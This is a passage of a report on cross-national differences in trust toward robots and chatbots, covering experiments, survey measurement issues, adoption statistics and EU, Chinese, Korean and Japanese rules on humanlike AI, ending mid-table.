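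These national results are exploratory, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say. Each version of the chatbot had about 100 users per country, so the difference between its effects in two countries has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of these would be statistically significant by chance even if the chatbot's design made no difference anywhere.

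An earlier experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 1,100 people in ten countries, gives another reason not to treat East Asia as a single region that is especially open to AI. Everyone chatted with the same chatbot and rated how humanlike it was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, but only 3.29 across Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States. Japanese and South Korean participants gave ratings closer to those of Germans and Americans than to those of Indonesians. Income or exposure to technology might explain this grouping better than Shinto or Buddhism, though ten countries are too few to tell.

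### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could answer this question by giving people in several countries the same advice from the same AI, with and without a body. Few have tried anything similar. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on eeriness and trust, identifies only two studies with samples from two named countries, one covering France and Japan and the other Australia and Denmark. Researchers usually compare different bodies within a single country. In a study cited in *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, for example, older people in Pakistan trusted the small humanoid Nao more than two less humanlike robots.

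The two hospitals described at the beginning are a good model for the experiment. In an advice-taking task, participants could judge how urgently imaginary patients need a doctor, with the AI's help. They could also rate their trust in the AI, so that researchers can check whether what they say matches what they do. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, which compares Japan and the United States, is a precedent for studying behaviour as well as opinions.

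A study of this question would need to put the robot in the same room as the participants. *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking* cites an earlier experiment in which people were more willing to follow unusual requests from a robot in front of them than from the same robot on video. Castelo and Sarvary used only pictures, as did Diana and colleagues, so their participants never experienced a robot's physical presence. The software version could use the same voice and wording as the robot but speak through an ordinary loudspeaker. *Seeing eye to eye* describes a similar comparison between a robotic head and a speaker, in which participants directed other robots in a simulated emergency and risked failing the mission.

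A study comparing countries should give half its participants a humanlike robot and half a plain one. Otherwise, a difference between countries could come from the robot's face rather than its body. The face could also hide the body's effect. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a physical robot and a virtual version of it influenced people's decisions equally in a simulated military task. The researchers suggest that both versions were so humanlike that physical presence made no further difference.

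An experiment comparing countries should have the agents give some bad advice. *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking* cites a study in which people rated a selfish agent more harshly when it had no body, so a body may make people more forgiving. If that tendency is stronger in one country, people there might follow a robot's bad advice more often than a chatbot's, which wouldn't show up if all the advice were good.

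Each participant should use both the robot and the speaker, because comparing a person's two scores removes much of the variation between people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations between two countries, an experiment would need about 3,100 people if each used only one of them, but about 630 if everyone used both and their two scores correlated at 0.6. Testing whether the interaction depends on the robot's appearance would take about four times as many people.

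Participants who use both the robot and the speaker may guess what the researchers are looking for. Half should therefore start with the robot and half with the speaker. The researchers could then check whether results from the first session alone, before participants knew there would be a second version, agree with the overall results.

A study of two countries could show an interaction but not explain it, because any two countries differ in religion, income, institutions and experience with robots. Japan, South Korea, China, Germany and the United States would make a better set. Like Japan, Germany has an ageing population and many industrial robots, but it has no Shinto or Buddhist tradition of comparable influence, which makes it particularly useful for comparison. The AI would also have to be available in every country studied. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had to leave out China because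 access to OpenAI's model was blocked there. Researchers could avoid this problem by running an open model on their own computers.

The pattern of results would help separate the explanations. If people trusted even the plain robot more than the speaker by a wider margin in Japan than in Germany, the physical body itself would matter more in Japan, as the idea of spirits in objects implies. If the margin were wider only for the humanlike robot, the more likely reason would be how people in each country react to human likeness. If a body increased trust by similar amounts in Japan and Germany but by less in the United States, that would point towards labour shortages or experience with robots. If the difference in the body's effect between countries were reliably smaller than 0.2 standard deviations for every pair of countries and both robots, culture could explain little about how much a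 body matters, at least for advice of this kind.

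## How far survey answers mean the same thing and predict behaviour

Most evidence on how countries differ consists of ratings. Its value depends on whether a 4 out of 5 means the same amount of trust in Japan as in the United States, and whether people who say they trust a machine also act as if they do.

### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of answering scales in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people tend to agree, some choose the ends of a scale and some stay near the middle. If one of these habits is more common in one country than in another, the national averages will differ even if people in both countries hold the same opinions.

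The country-by-embodiment interaction gives some protection against biased answers, because calculating it starts with subtracting a rating of software from a rating of robots. Four hypothetical people have identical opinions, which unbiased answers would put at 3.8 for robots and 3.4 for software on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Habit of answering | Rating of robots | Rating of software | Difference |
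|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Adds half a point to every answer | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Doubles every distance from the midpoint | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Halves every distance from the midpoint | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Subtraction removes the added half point, but a tendency to choose extremes still multiplies the difference. If everyone in country A answered as in the third row and everyone in country B answered as in the fourth, the interaction would be 0.6, even though people in the two countries agree completely.

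Even a constant tendency to agree doesn't fully cancel out of the difference between two ratings when one is near the top of the scale. Suppose the tendency adds half a point and the scale ends at 5. Someone whose unbiased ratings would be 4.8 and 4.2 would answer 5 and 4.7, shrinking the difference from 0.6 to 0.3.

Researchers can undo a uniform stretch by dividing each country's difference by its standard deviation, but this also removes real differences in how strongly people feel. In Zhang and colleagues' data on China and the United States, this correction changed a slightly negative interaction into a slightly positive one. A cruder but safer method is to count the people who rate robots above software. Stretching someone's answers doesn't reverse their order, so it doesn't affect the count, but the count ignores how large each person's preference is.

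Several of the comparisons with Japan would look different if Japanese participants avoided the ends of scales. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), participants in Japan and the United States played a game for money, then rated six emotions, such as happiness and guilt, from 0 to 6. When both players had cooperated, the Japanese participants reported extreme feelings as readily as the Americans did. Japanese people therefore do not avoid extremes on every questionnaire, although they may still do so when they judge a picture of a robot.

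### Levels of measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the property of a scale that the same score stands for the same attitude in each group compared. Researchers usually test it with a model of how each answer arises:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the answer rises with each unit of trust. The intercept is the expected answer when trust is at the model's zero point, and the error is everything else that affects the answer. Researchers fit the model in each country and test how much of it they can hold equal across countries.

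Configural invariance, the weakest level, requires only that the same questions group together in every country. It would fail if four questions about a hospital robot all measured trust in the robot in one country, but two of them measured trust in the hospital in another. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which lets researchers compare relationships, such as how steeply trust rises with experience. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and equal averages imply equal trust only when it holds. A national tendency to agree shifts the intercepts, which breaks scalar invariance. A tendency to choose extreme answers also changes the loadings, which breaks metric invariance as well.

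Ranking countries by average trust requires scalar invariance. Estimating the interaction requires slightly less, because the intercepts may differ between countries as long as they differ by the same amount for robots and for software. If Chinese respondents add 0.3 points to both answers, the interaction doesn't change. But if the Chinese word for "robot" sounds friendlier than the English one, and the Chinese word for "software" does not, the difference in wording biases the interaction.

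Researchers can test invariance only if they measure each attitude with several questions. Zhang and colleagues asked only one question about each kind of AI, which rules out this test for their main comparison. Their scale of general readiness to trust was far less reliable in the United States than in China, which suggests that questions can work differently in the two countries. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review, recommends uniform measurement tools and repeating studies across cultures. Uniform wording would help, but researchers would still have to check that it works the same way in each language.

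### What people picture when they read "robot" or "AI"

Two people can use a rating scale in the same way but have different machines in mind. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China. When a survey asks about a "chatbot", a Chinese respondent may well think of DeepSeek and an American of ChatGPT.

The word "robot" can refer to a wider range of machines. In a small study comparing 18 people in Saudi Arabia with 18 in the United Kingdom, participants trusted a remotely operated healthcare robot less than a robot guide dog or a factory robot. If people in one country think of hospitals when they read "robot" and people in another think of factories, a survey would show a national difference in trust even if everyone felt the same about each machine.

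Pooling many studies does not solve the problem. One ranking of 36 countries averages the trust scores in published research on a scale from 0 to 100. Norway, Lesotho and Iraq come second, third and fourth, but the ranking draws on only two studies from each, compared with 146 from the United States. India scores 69.5 and the United States 61.5, but among studies in the four most common settings, 14 of the 22 from India concern shopping and 24 of the 42 from the United States concern healthcare. India's score may be higher because people find it easier to trust AI in shopping than in healthcare.

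A researcher can avoid much of this by showing everyone the same machine, ideally in person. This rarely happens in research on culture and trust. Cirasa and Conti, in *Mapping trust and cultural dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, searched two databases for articles published between 2015 and June 2025. Of the 104 they found, seven measured both trust and culture, and none put participants in front of a physical robot.

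Cirasa and Conti describe these seven studies as using virtual reality, but five showed videos and the other two showed no robot. Three of the video studies were about the same kind of simulated peacekeeping robot, which gave people orders and was sometimes armed. The two studies that showed no robot were among the largest, with 986 and 1,341 participants, so about three-quarters of all participants rated robots they had to imagine.

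The seven studies are hard to combine for other reasons too. Across them, researchers measured trust with three published questionnaires or their own questions, and most did not define trust. They generally treated culture as nationality. One study had only Chinese participants, so it could not compare countries.

The search left out conference papers, where robotics researchers publish much of their work, and everything before 2015. Experiments with physical robots in several countries may therefore exist outside the review. Cirasa and Conti mention, for example, a comparison of an Arabic-speaking robot in Lebanon with an English-speaking one in the United States. Rhetorical cues raised the robot's credibility more among the Arabic speakers. Still, the review explains that so little is known about physical presence because such experiments are expensive and researchers must adjust the robot's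 language, tone of voice and distance from the participant for each country.

A robot on a screen cannot bump into the viewer, block a doorway or hold out a hand. If these actions worry people more in one country than in another, the difference may not appear until people meet the robot in person.

### Cooperation with AI in Japan and the United States

Economic games measure what people do when their own money is at stake. Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each participant played one game once, with either another person or a disembodied AI agent. Participants read only that developers were building the AI to care about the outcomes of its decisions much as people do.

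In the trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by not cooperating. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

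| Cooperative choice | Japan, % | United States, % |
|---|---|---|
| First player trusts a human | 68 | 74 |
| First player trusts the AI | 79 | 78 |
| Second player repays a human's trust | 66 | 75 |
| Second player repays the AI's trust | 56 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a human | 41 | 49 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with the AI | 42 | 36 |

Americans were 41 percentage points less likely to repay the AI than to repay a human. Among Japanese participants, the gap was 10 points and not statistically significant. Karpus and colleagues found a significant interaction between country and type of partner for these second players (p = .006). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among players who expected their partner to cooperate, the difference between the countries was in the same direction but not significant.

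Japanese and American participants differed in how fairly they treated the AI, but hardly in how much they trusted it. Only the first player in the trust game makes themselves vulnerable to the AI, and almost the same share did so in both countries (79% and 78%). The second player already knows that the AI has cooperated and decides only whether to take advantage of it. In that role, Japanese participants treated the AI more fairly than Americans did, although fewer of them had expected it to cooperate (70% against 83%).

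Japanese participants who exploited the AI also felt guiltier about it, rating their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans. The Japanese participants felt about as bad about exploiting the AI as about exploiting a person. Guilt might explain their behaviour, but Karpus and colleagues measured it after the game, so the results cannot show that expecting to feel guilty stopped other participants from being selfish. The researchers also suggest that Japanese participants may care more about their reputation, or may be more likely to imagine a human who benefits from the AI's success.

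Attitude surveys would not have clearly predicted this result. Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and South Korea viewed robots less positively than Westerners did, but also evidence that Japanese people more readily see artificial agents as similar to humans. They therefore preregistered two competing predictions, that Japanese participants would exploit the AI less than American participants would and that both groups would exploit it equally.

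The experiment is weaker evidence that Japanese people do not exploit AI at all. Across both games, 61% of the relevant Japanese players cooperated with the AI and 69% with a human. If the true gap is that large, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that driverless taxis may succeed in Tokyo before New York because people in Tokyo would be less inclined to cut in front of them. They base this prediction about machines with bodies on an experiment with software. A body could matter less in Japan, because participants there already treated bodiless AI almost as well as a person. It could matter more in the United States if people felt guiltier about exploiting a machine they could see. A body would then improve how people treat AI more in the United States than in Japan, the opposite of what popular accounts of Japan suggest. Researchers could test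 this by having participants play the same games with a robot across the table.

### Stated trust and the advice people follow

People in different countries can also report different levels of trust and then act alike. In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) had 302 people in India and 351 in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) play drone operators in an online simulation. Participants had 30 seconds for each decision as they tried to save lives in a rescue or limit deaths in an attack. Each participant worked with an AI expert on some decisions and a human expert on others. Both experts existed only on screen, so the AI had no body.

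After the missions, the Indian participants rated their trust in the human 0.44 points higher than their trust in the AI, while the OECD participants rated their trust in the AI 0.23 points higher. Nearly all of this difference between the samples came from judgements of capability. Both samples considered the human more morally trustworthy, by about the same amount.

The operators' decisions did not follow these ratings. In both samples, people were as likely to depart from the human's advice as from the AI's. The margins of error rule out a difference of more than about seven percentage points between the samples in how much they favoured one kind of expert. From the questionnaire alone, a researcher would have expected Indian operators to listen more to the human and OECD operators more to the AI.

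The task may partly explain this. Agrawal and colleagues designed the options so that none was clearly best. One might save more people on average, while another was more likely to save at least someone. Participants could choose by their own taste for risk and pay little attention to who advised them. The Indian participants also differed in more than culture. They came from a different recruitment website, were ten years older on average and were far more likely to have studied mathematics (81% against 36%). Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the differences in stated trust.

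Differences between studies can also look like an interaction between country and embodiment. In an earlier study that Agrawal and colleagues cite, Indian participants who saw a picture of the robot Pepper trusted it more than Americans and Germans did. In the drone simulation, Indian participants trusted the on-screen AI slightly less than OECD participants did. This contrast could mean that a body raises trust more in India, but it could also come from the studies' different tasks, scales or samples.

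Stated trust and behaviour also differ when AI gives moral advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. It defines artificial moral advisers as autonomous AI systems that offer ethical recommendations, so they do not need a body. People generally trusted human advisers more, especially when the advice was utilitarian, aiming for the best overall outcome rather than following moral rules. Yet they tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice, particularly when it appealed to rules. This finding pools all 12 countries, so it does not on its own show that the gap between trust and behaviour is equally wide in each.

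One reason for such gaps is that people rely on whatever is easy to consult. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered teaching staff more credible than AI but used AI more, because it was always available and let them ask questions anonymously. How embarrassed people feel about asking another person may well vary between countries. If it does, people in one country could use chatbots more than people in another without trusting them more. A robot in a classroom or hospital ward would offer less privacy, since other people can hear the question.

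### Who uses chatbots

If attitudes drove adoption, the countries that trust AI most should use it most. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the first three months of 2026, based on usage data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The estimated share was 17.8% worldwide and highest in the United Arab Emirates (70.1%) and Singapore (63.4%). The table shows some of these estimates beside the earlier survey results on trust, with a dash where a survey did not cover the country.

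| Country | Used generative AI, early 2026, % | Trust AI, % (Edelman) | Average trust, 1–7 (Cvetkovic and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 48.4 | – | 3.01 |
| France | 47.8 | – | 3.19 |
| United Kingdom | 42.2 | 36 | – |
| South Korea | 37.1 | – | – |
| United States | 31.3 | 32 | 3.42 |
| Germany | 31.1 | 39 | 3.14 |
| South Africa | 23.1 | – | 4.45 |
| Japan | 22.5 | – | 3.81 |
| Brazil | 19.1 | 67 | 4.55 |
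| China | 16.4 | 87 | – |

Across 11 of the 12 countries that Cvetkovic and colleagues surveyed, use tends to be lower where average trust is higher (rank correlation −0.82). Income accounts for some of this, but the correlation is still −0.68 without Brazil and South Africa, the two poorest of the 11. Concern about AI does not predict use. Across 11 countries in the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, the rank correlation between low concern and high use is −0.05.

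This does not mean that trust puts people off using AI, because Cvetkovic and colleagues surveyed only people who had already used it. Where few people use AI, those who do are probably enthusiasts. As use spreads, more sceptical people join them, which can lower the country's average trust score even if nobody changes their mind.

Microsoft's usage estimates have problems too. Estimated use rose by only 0.1 percentage points in China in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 6.4 in South Korea and 3.4 in Japan, perhaps because Microsoft has less data on the use of Chinese services. The estimates also conflict with Gillespie and colleagues' online panels, in which regular use was more common in emerging economies than in advanced ones. Microsoft puts usage at 15.4% in the Global South and 27.5% in the Global North. Much of the conflict must come from who answers online surveys and what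 counts as AI.

#### Why use differs from trust

Internet access limits AI use, whatever people's attitudes. About 66% of people in the Global South have internet access, compared with 90% in the North. Dividing each region's rate of AI use by its rate of internet access gives roughly 23% for the South and 31% for the North, which reduces the gap from 12 points to about 7. Digital skills also differ, at 48% in the South and 70% in the North.

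The quality of the available products also matters. AI use in South Korea grew from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026, and in Japan from 16.7% to 22.5%. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* also reports that Japan rose from 43rd to 35th place in ChatGPT use in one quarter. Deep traditions such as animism cannot explain changes this fast. Microsoft connects the growth to models that handle Korean and Japanese better. On one standard knowledge test, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o, which cut the gap with English from 20 points to 9. The Decoder also cites a new national AI law in South Korea and a fashion for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli.

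Governments can also speed up adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the lead of countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Norway to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* puts trust in AI in the Emirates at about 67%, roughly twice the American level, and argues that early programmes built the trust that later made adoption rapid. Trust and use go together in the Emirates, unlike in most of the table, but policy may have produced both.

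Attitudes could still affect how fast use grows. Microsoft points to the positive mood in Thailand and Turkey, where the number of users has grown by more than 30% since the first half of 2025. But the same rise in percentage points produces a higher growth rate in countries where use starts low. Use rose by 3.3 percentage points in Thailand, to 12.4%, and by the same amount in Norway, to 48.6%.

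Age differences within countries are also large. According to the OECD (2026), three-quarters of students in its member countries use generative AI, compared with 12.5% of retired and other inactive people. Japan's older population would therefore lower the country's overall use of generative AI even if Japanese people felt the same about it as Americans of the same age.

### Who buys robots

The number of robots in use is an even poorer guide to public attitudes, because the people who encounter robots rarely chose them. Factory owners buy industrial robots, and hotel managers buy delivery robots. A hotel guest who shares a lift with a delivery robot may accept it without trusting it or wanting it there.

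The order of countries also depends on the measure. In newer figures from The Robot Report, a trade publication, South Korea is still far ahead of Germany and Japan in industrial robots per worker. China, with 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, is still behind the United States. But Chinese factories installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, and recent installations there are about ten times the American number.

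Policy is one reason, since it can lead to robot installations whether or not the Chinese public likes them. China has had a national robotics strategy for ten years, and *Press Releases* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) describe a new five-year plan that puts robots at the centre of the country's industry.

The IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom* covers service robots, which work outside factories. It reports that, compared with 2023, companies sold 14% more robots for transport and logistics in 2024 (102,900) and 11% fewer for hospitality (more than 42,000). The number of robots for rent grew by 31%, which suggests that the purchase price deters some customers. A restaurant can return a rented robot if diners dislike it, so rentals might be a better measure of acceptance than sales.

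These are worldwide totals. The IFR publishes reports on industrial robots for about 40 countries, but it sorts its service-robot statistics by application, and the sample of companies changes from year to year. The figures therefore cannot show whether people meet more humanoids or delivery robots in Japan than in Germany. They also come from an IFR survey of more than 900 companies about their sales, and robots that have been sold may not be in use.

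A better measure of behaviour would keep price and supply the same and let people choose. A hotel chain could offer guests in Osaka and Munich the same robot and phone app, both free, and record which they use to ask for towels or directions. Comparing the robot's share of requests would show whether guests are more drawn to an embodied agent in one city than in the other, without relying on survey ratings.

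## What the differences imply for rules on deploying robots and chatbots

A company that sells one AI agent in Osaka, Munich and Shanghai can change the agent's face, manner and tasks for each city. Lawmakers have to decide how much of this to allow. One position is that agents should match what people in each place expect. The other is that people feeling comfortable with a machine is no evidence that it is safe, so the same protections should apply everywhere.

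### Adapting agents to local expectations

An agent that unsettles people can do harm even when it works perfectly. A patient bothered by an android's lifelike face may refuse its help or ignore its correct advice about dressing a wound. Castelo and Sarvary's results suggest that choosing a less humanlike robot would matter more to patients in Chicago than to those in Osaka.

Similar reasoning applies to the roles that agents may fill. In Syrdal and colleagues' survey, British respondents were more likely than Japanese ones to rule out humanoids for caring and other work that calls for human qualities. Residents of a British care home may object to a robot carer even if it is safe. Their objection deserves weight, because they would have to live with the robot.

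The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already requires manufacturers to make autonomous machines respond to people "adequately and appropriately", where relevant through words, gestures, facial expressions or movement. Manufacturers must also minimise operators' psychological stress. If people in Naples and Helsinki differ in how close they let strangers stand, a robot may need to keep a different distance in each city to meet the same requirements.

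Nationality is a poor guide to what an individual wants, since it accounted for only about 6% of the variance in attitudes in Bautista and colleagues' survey. Even if two countries' averages were far apart, by two standard deviations of the national averages, a random person from the more comfortable country would be more comfortable than a random person from the other only about 64% of the time. Settings that each user can change would suit people better than a different default for each country.

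Governments may also define "local expectations" to suit themselves. China's draft rules on humanlike AI required training data to reflect traditional Chinese culture and "socialist core values", according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final text kept only the requirement on socialist core values. Both versions adapt the agent to values the state has chosen, which users may not share.

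*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. According to the paper, American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets users choose their relationship with it, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm, while Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and tries to build values into the service. Countries can therefore differ in what they protect people from, as well as in what people find pleasant.

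These differences don't justify stricter or looser rules for robots than for chatbots in particular countries. The most direct comparison, between China and the United States, found almost no difference in how much having a body affects people's trust in an AI agent.

### Applying the same protections everywhere

A heavy robot that falls on someone will injure them whether or not they like robots. With advice, high trust can increase the harm, because people who trust an agent may check it less. Suppose an AI companion gives 20 dangerous pieces of health advice in each of two countries. If people follow 80% of them in country A and 40% in country B, they act on 16 in A and 8 in B. A regulator in country A who relaxed the rules because people were comfortable with the companion would be relaxing them where its mistakes do the most harm.

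But people in country A also follow 784 good pieces of advice, compared with 392 in country B. A warning that only frightened people away from taking advice would prevent some harm but lose much more benefit. Protections should instead make bad advice rarer or easier to recognise.

The argument also assumes that people who report more trust follow more advice, but that was not true of the drone operators Agrawal and colleagues studied. So people in China, who report high trust in AI, may be no more likely than Americans to follow a chatbot's bad advice. Regulators who want to know where people over-rely on AI have to measure people's behavior.

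The same protection can also help some people more than others. A small "AI" label may be enough for a student who uses chatbots every day but mean little to a pensioner who has never used one. Such differences justify adapting the explanation but not dropping the protection, so lawmakers can specify what users must understand and let the wording and format vary.

The two positions are therefore compatible for much of an agent's design. A company can change a robot's voice or greeting for each country without changing its emergency stop. The positions conflict when the adaptation itself creates the danger. Some older people, for example, might most want a companion that speaks like an absent daughter. If that version is also the most likely to make them dependent on it, its popularity is a reason to examine it more closely.

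### Disclosure and machinery rules in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to chatbots, humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets. The duty does not cover industrial robots that work in closed settings away from people. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

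The disclosure duty applies to both software and robots, but providers need not disclose what is already obvious. A robot's body can make it obvious that it is AI. The European Commission says visible mechanical parts make AI more obvious, while a close imitation of a living thing makes it less obvious. The Slovenian regulator AKOS cites a dancing robot with visible mechanics as an obvious case. A robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal still needs a disclosure.

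The exception for obvious AI is narrow. Providers have to consider how familiar everyone likely to encounter the system is with AI, as well as relevant social, cultural and linguistic factors. They cannot rely on the exception if the public can use the system and the AI would be less obvious to children, older people or people with disabilities. One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including health advice and AI companions to which users could become emotionally attached.

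According to the Commission, disclosure is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. That fits the case for uniform protection, because too much trust is as much a problem as too little. But disclosure can do little about attachment among people who already know what is being disclosed, like the Lovot owner in Gray's fieldwork.

The Machinery Regulation starts from physical risk. It will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, replacing a 2006 directive. Autonomous machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and manufacturers must reduce the risks of collisions, falls and unexpected starts. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the regulation also requires autonomous machines to respond appropriately to people and, where relevant, to communicate what they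 are about to do and why.

The regulation leaves little room for national differences. Member states may not block a machine that complies with it for reasons that the regulation covers, and they cannot tighten or relax its safety requirements to suit their citizens' attitudes to robots. In the first 40 recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the European Union cites accidents, consumers' inexperience and gaps that AI and robotics have opened in older safety law, but not public attitudes to robots.

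#### A possible gap for talking robots

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the two laws apply together. An AI system in a machine can count as high-risk if it performs a safety function and the machine needs an outside safety assessment. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to such a system, and Article 50 is not one of them.

The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the AI Act provisions that those requirements must reflect, and Article 50 is not on that list either.

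The amendment probably makes no difference to a robot with separate systems for talking and for avoiding collisions. AI that only assists the user does not count as a safety component, so the talking system would still have to disclose what it is. But if a single AI system both holds the conversation and stops the robot from hitting people, a literal reading of the amended law would exempt the robot from a disclosure duty that applies to a chatbot with the same voice. A court might well reject that reading, because the Commission's guidelines list humanoid robots among the systems that Article 50 covers.

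### China's rules on humanlike services and humanoid robots

China's main rules on AI companions, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication in sustained emotional interaction with the public. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

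The text mentions words, images, sound and video but does not specifically mention bodies. The measures should therefore apply to a robot that comforts its owner in a humanlike way, but not to one that only carries towels.

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them how long they have been using the service after every two hours of continuous use. They may not flatter users to the point of emotional dependence, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. If a user shows clear signs of being suicidal or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. These duties go well beyond disclosure and could help even someone who knows that a companion is a machine.

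The stated reasons for China's rules on emotional AI concern risks and orderly development. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) mentions information security and users' emotional dependence. China has very high reported trust in AI and strict rules on emotional AI, as supporters of uniform protection would recommend, but none of these reasons suggests that the high trust led to the rules.

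In February 2026, a Chinese standards committee released a separate framework for organising technical standards on humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* describes it as the country's first to cover their whole life cycle. More than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users took part. The framework, which is not itself a law, has six areas, including limbs and components, complete systems, and safety and ethics.

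In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), Duan, Wang and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun see these rules as layers of one system, with rules for interaction, virtual characters and physical bodies, and ethics review underneath. They link the layers through a single risk, that a humanlike agent will influence people's feelings and behaviour, and ask how this risk grows and spreads.

A body might well increase that risk, but the evidence is mixed. Gelbrich and colleagues found that robots seemed less warm than chatbots on average, although their data provide little evidence about companions that people live with for years. The physical dangers of a robot are a much stronger reason for extra rules.

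### South Korea, Japan and international standards

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates AI systems mainly by how people use them. Operators have extra duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, hiring, lending and transport, where mistakes can affect people's lives, safety or rights. They must also tell users in advance when a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI. This duty is the same for a generative chatbot and a robot that runs on the same model. The act's full title includes building a foundation for trust, which makes trust a goal of the law but isn't evidence of how much Koreans trust AI.

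Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is much less strict. It sets up a national strategy and calls for companies to cooperate with government policy, but it contains no fines and no specific duty to disclose the use of AI. Existing laws, including product safety law, deal with most specific harms.

Japan is also the clearest case of a government citing public attitudes. In its summary of the bill, the Cabinet Office argued that Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI, and that many people were anxious about the technology. That anxiety does not fit well with the image of a nation at ease with intelligent machines. The government responded with a law meant to encourage AI as well as manage its risks, which shows that public anxiety need not lead to strict rules.

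International standards for robots deal mainly with physical risk. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots that carry things, help people move or transport them. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* compares China's framework with ISO 10218, among others. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but manufacturers often use them to show that a product is safe.

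Humanoids pose a problem that older standards were not written to address. Cutting the power usually makes an industrial arm safer, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person beside it. ISO has therefore begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance to stay upright. Public enthusiasm for robots does not reduce the danger, which depends on the robot's weight, height and speed.

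The table compares what triggers the duties under each set of rules.

| Rules | Main trigger | Effect of having a body | Reasons or aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Direct interaction that is not obviously with AI | Visible mechanics can remove the duty | Deception and over-reliance |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Physical risk, with some duties on stress and communication | Moving parts are required | Accidents and gaps in safety law |
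| China's interim measures | Humanlike emotional interaction | None stated | Dependence, security and orderly development |
| China's humanoid standards | Humanoid robots and other embodied AI | Defines the subject | Technical standards, safety and ethics |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact use or generative AI | None in itself | Rights, competitiveness and trust |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | AI in general, with no specific product duties | None in itself | Slow adoption and public anxiety |
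| ISO robot standards | Physical risk | Defines the subject | Preventing injury |

### A companion for older people in three markets

Suppose a company makes a companion for older people who live alone. It chats with its owner, reminds her to take her pills and remembers her grandchildren's names. The company sells it as a phone app and as a knee-high robot on wheels, with the same conversation software in both.

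| Market | App | What changes with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Disclosure, probably with periodic reminders | Machinery or electrical safety law also applies |
| China | Disclosure, time reminders, safeguards against dependence and emergency contacts | Physical safety standards become relevant, and app-store checks may not apply |
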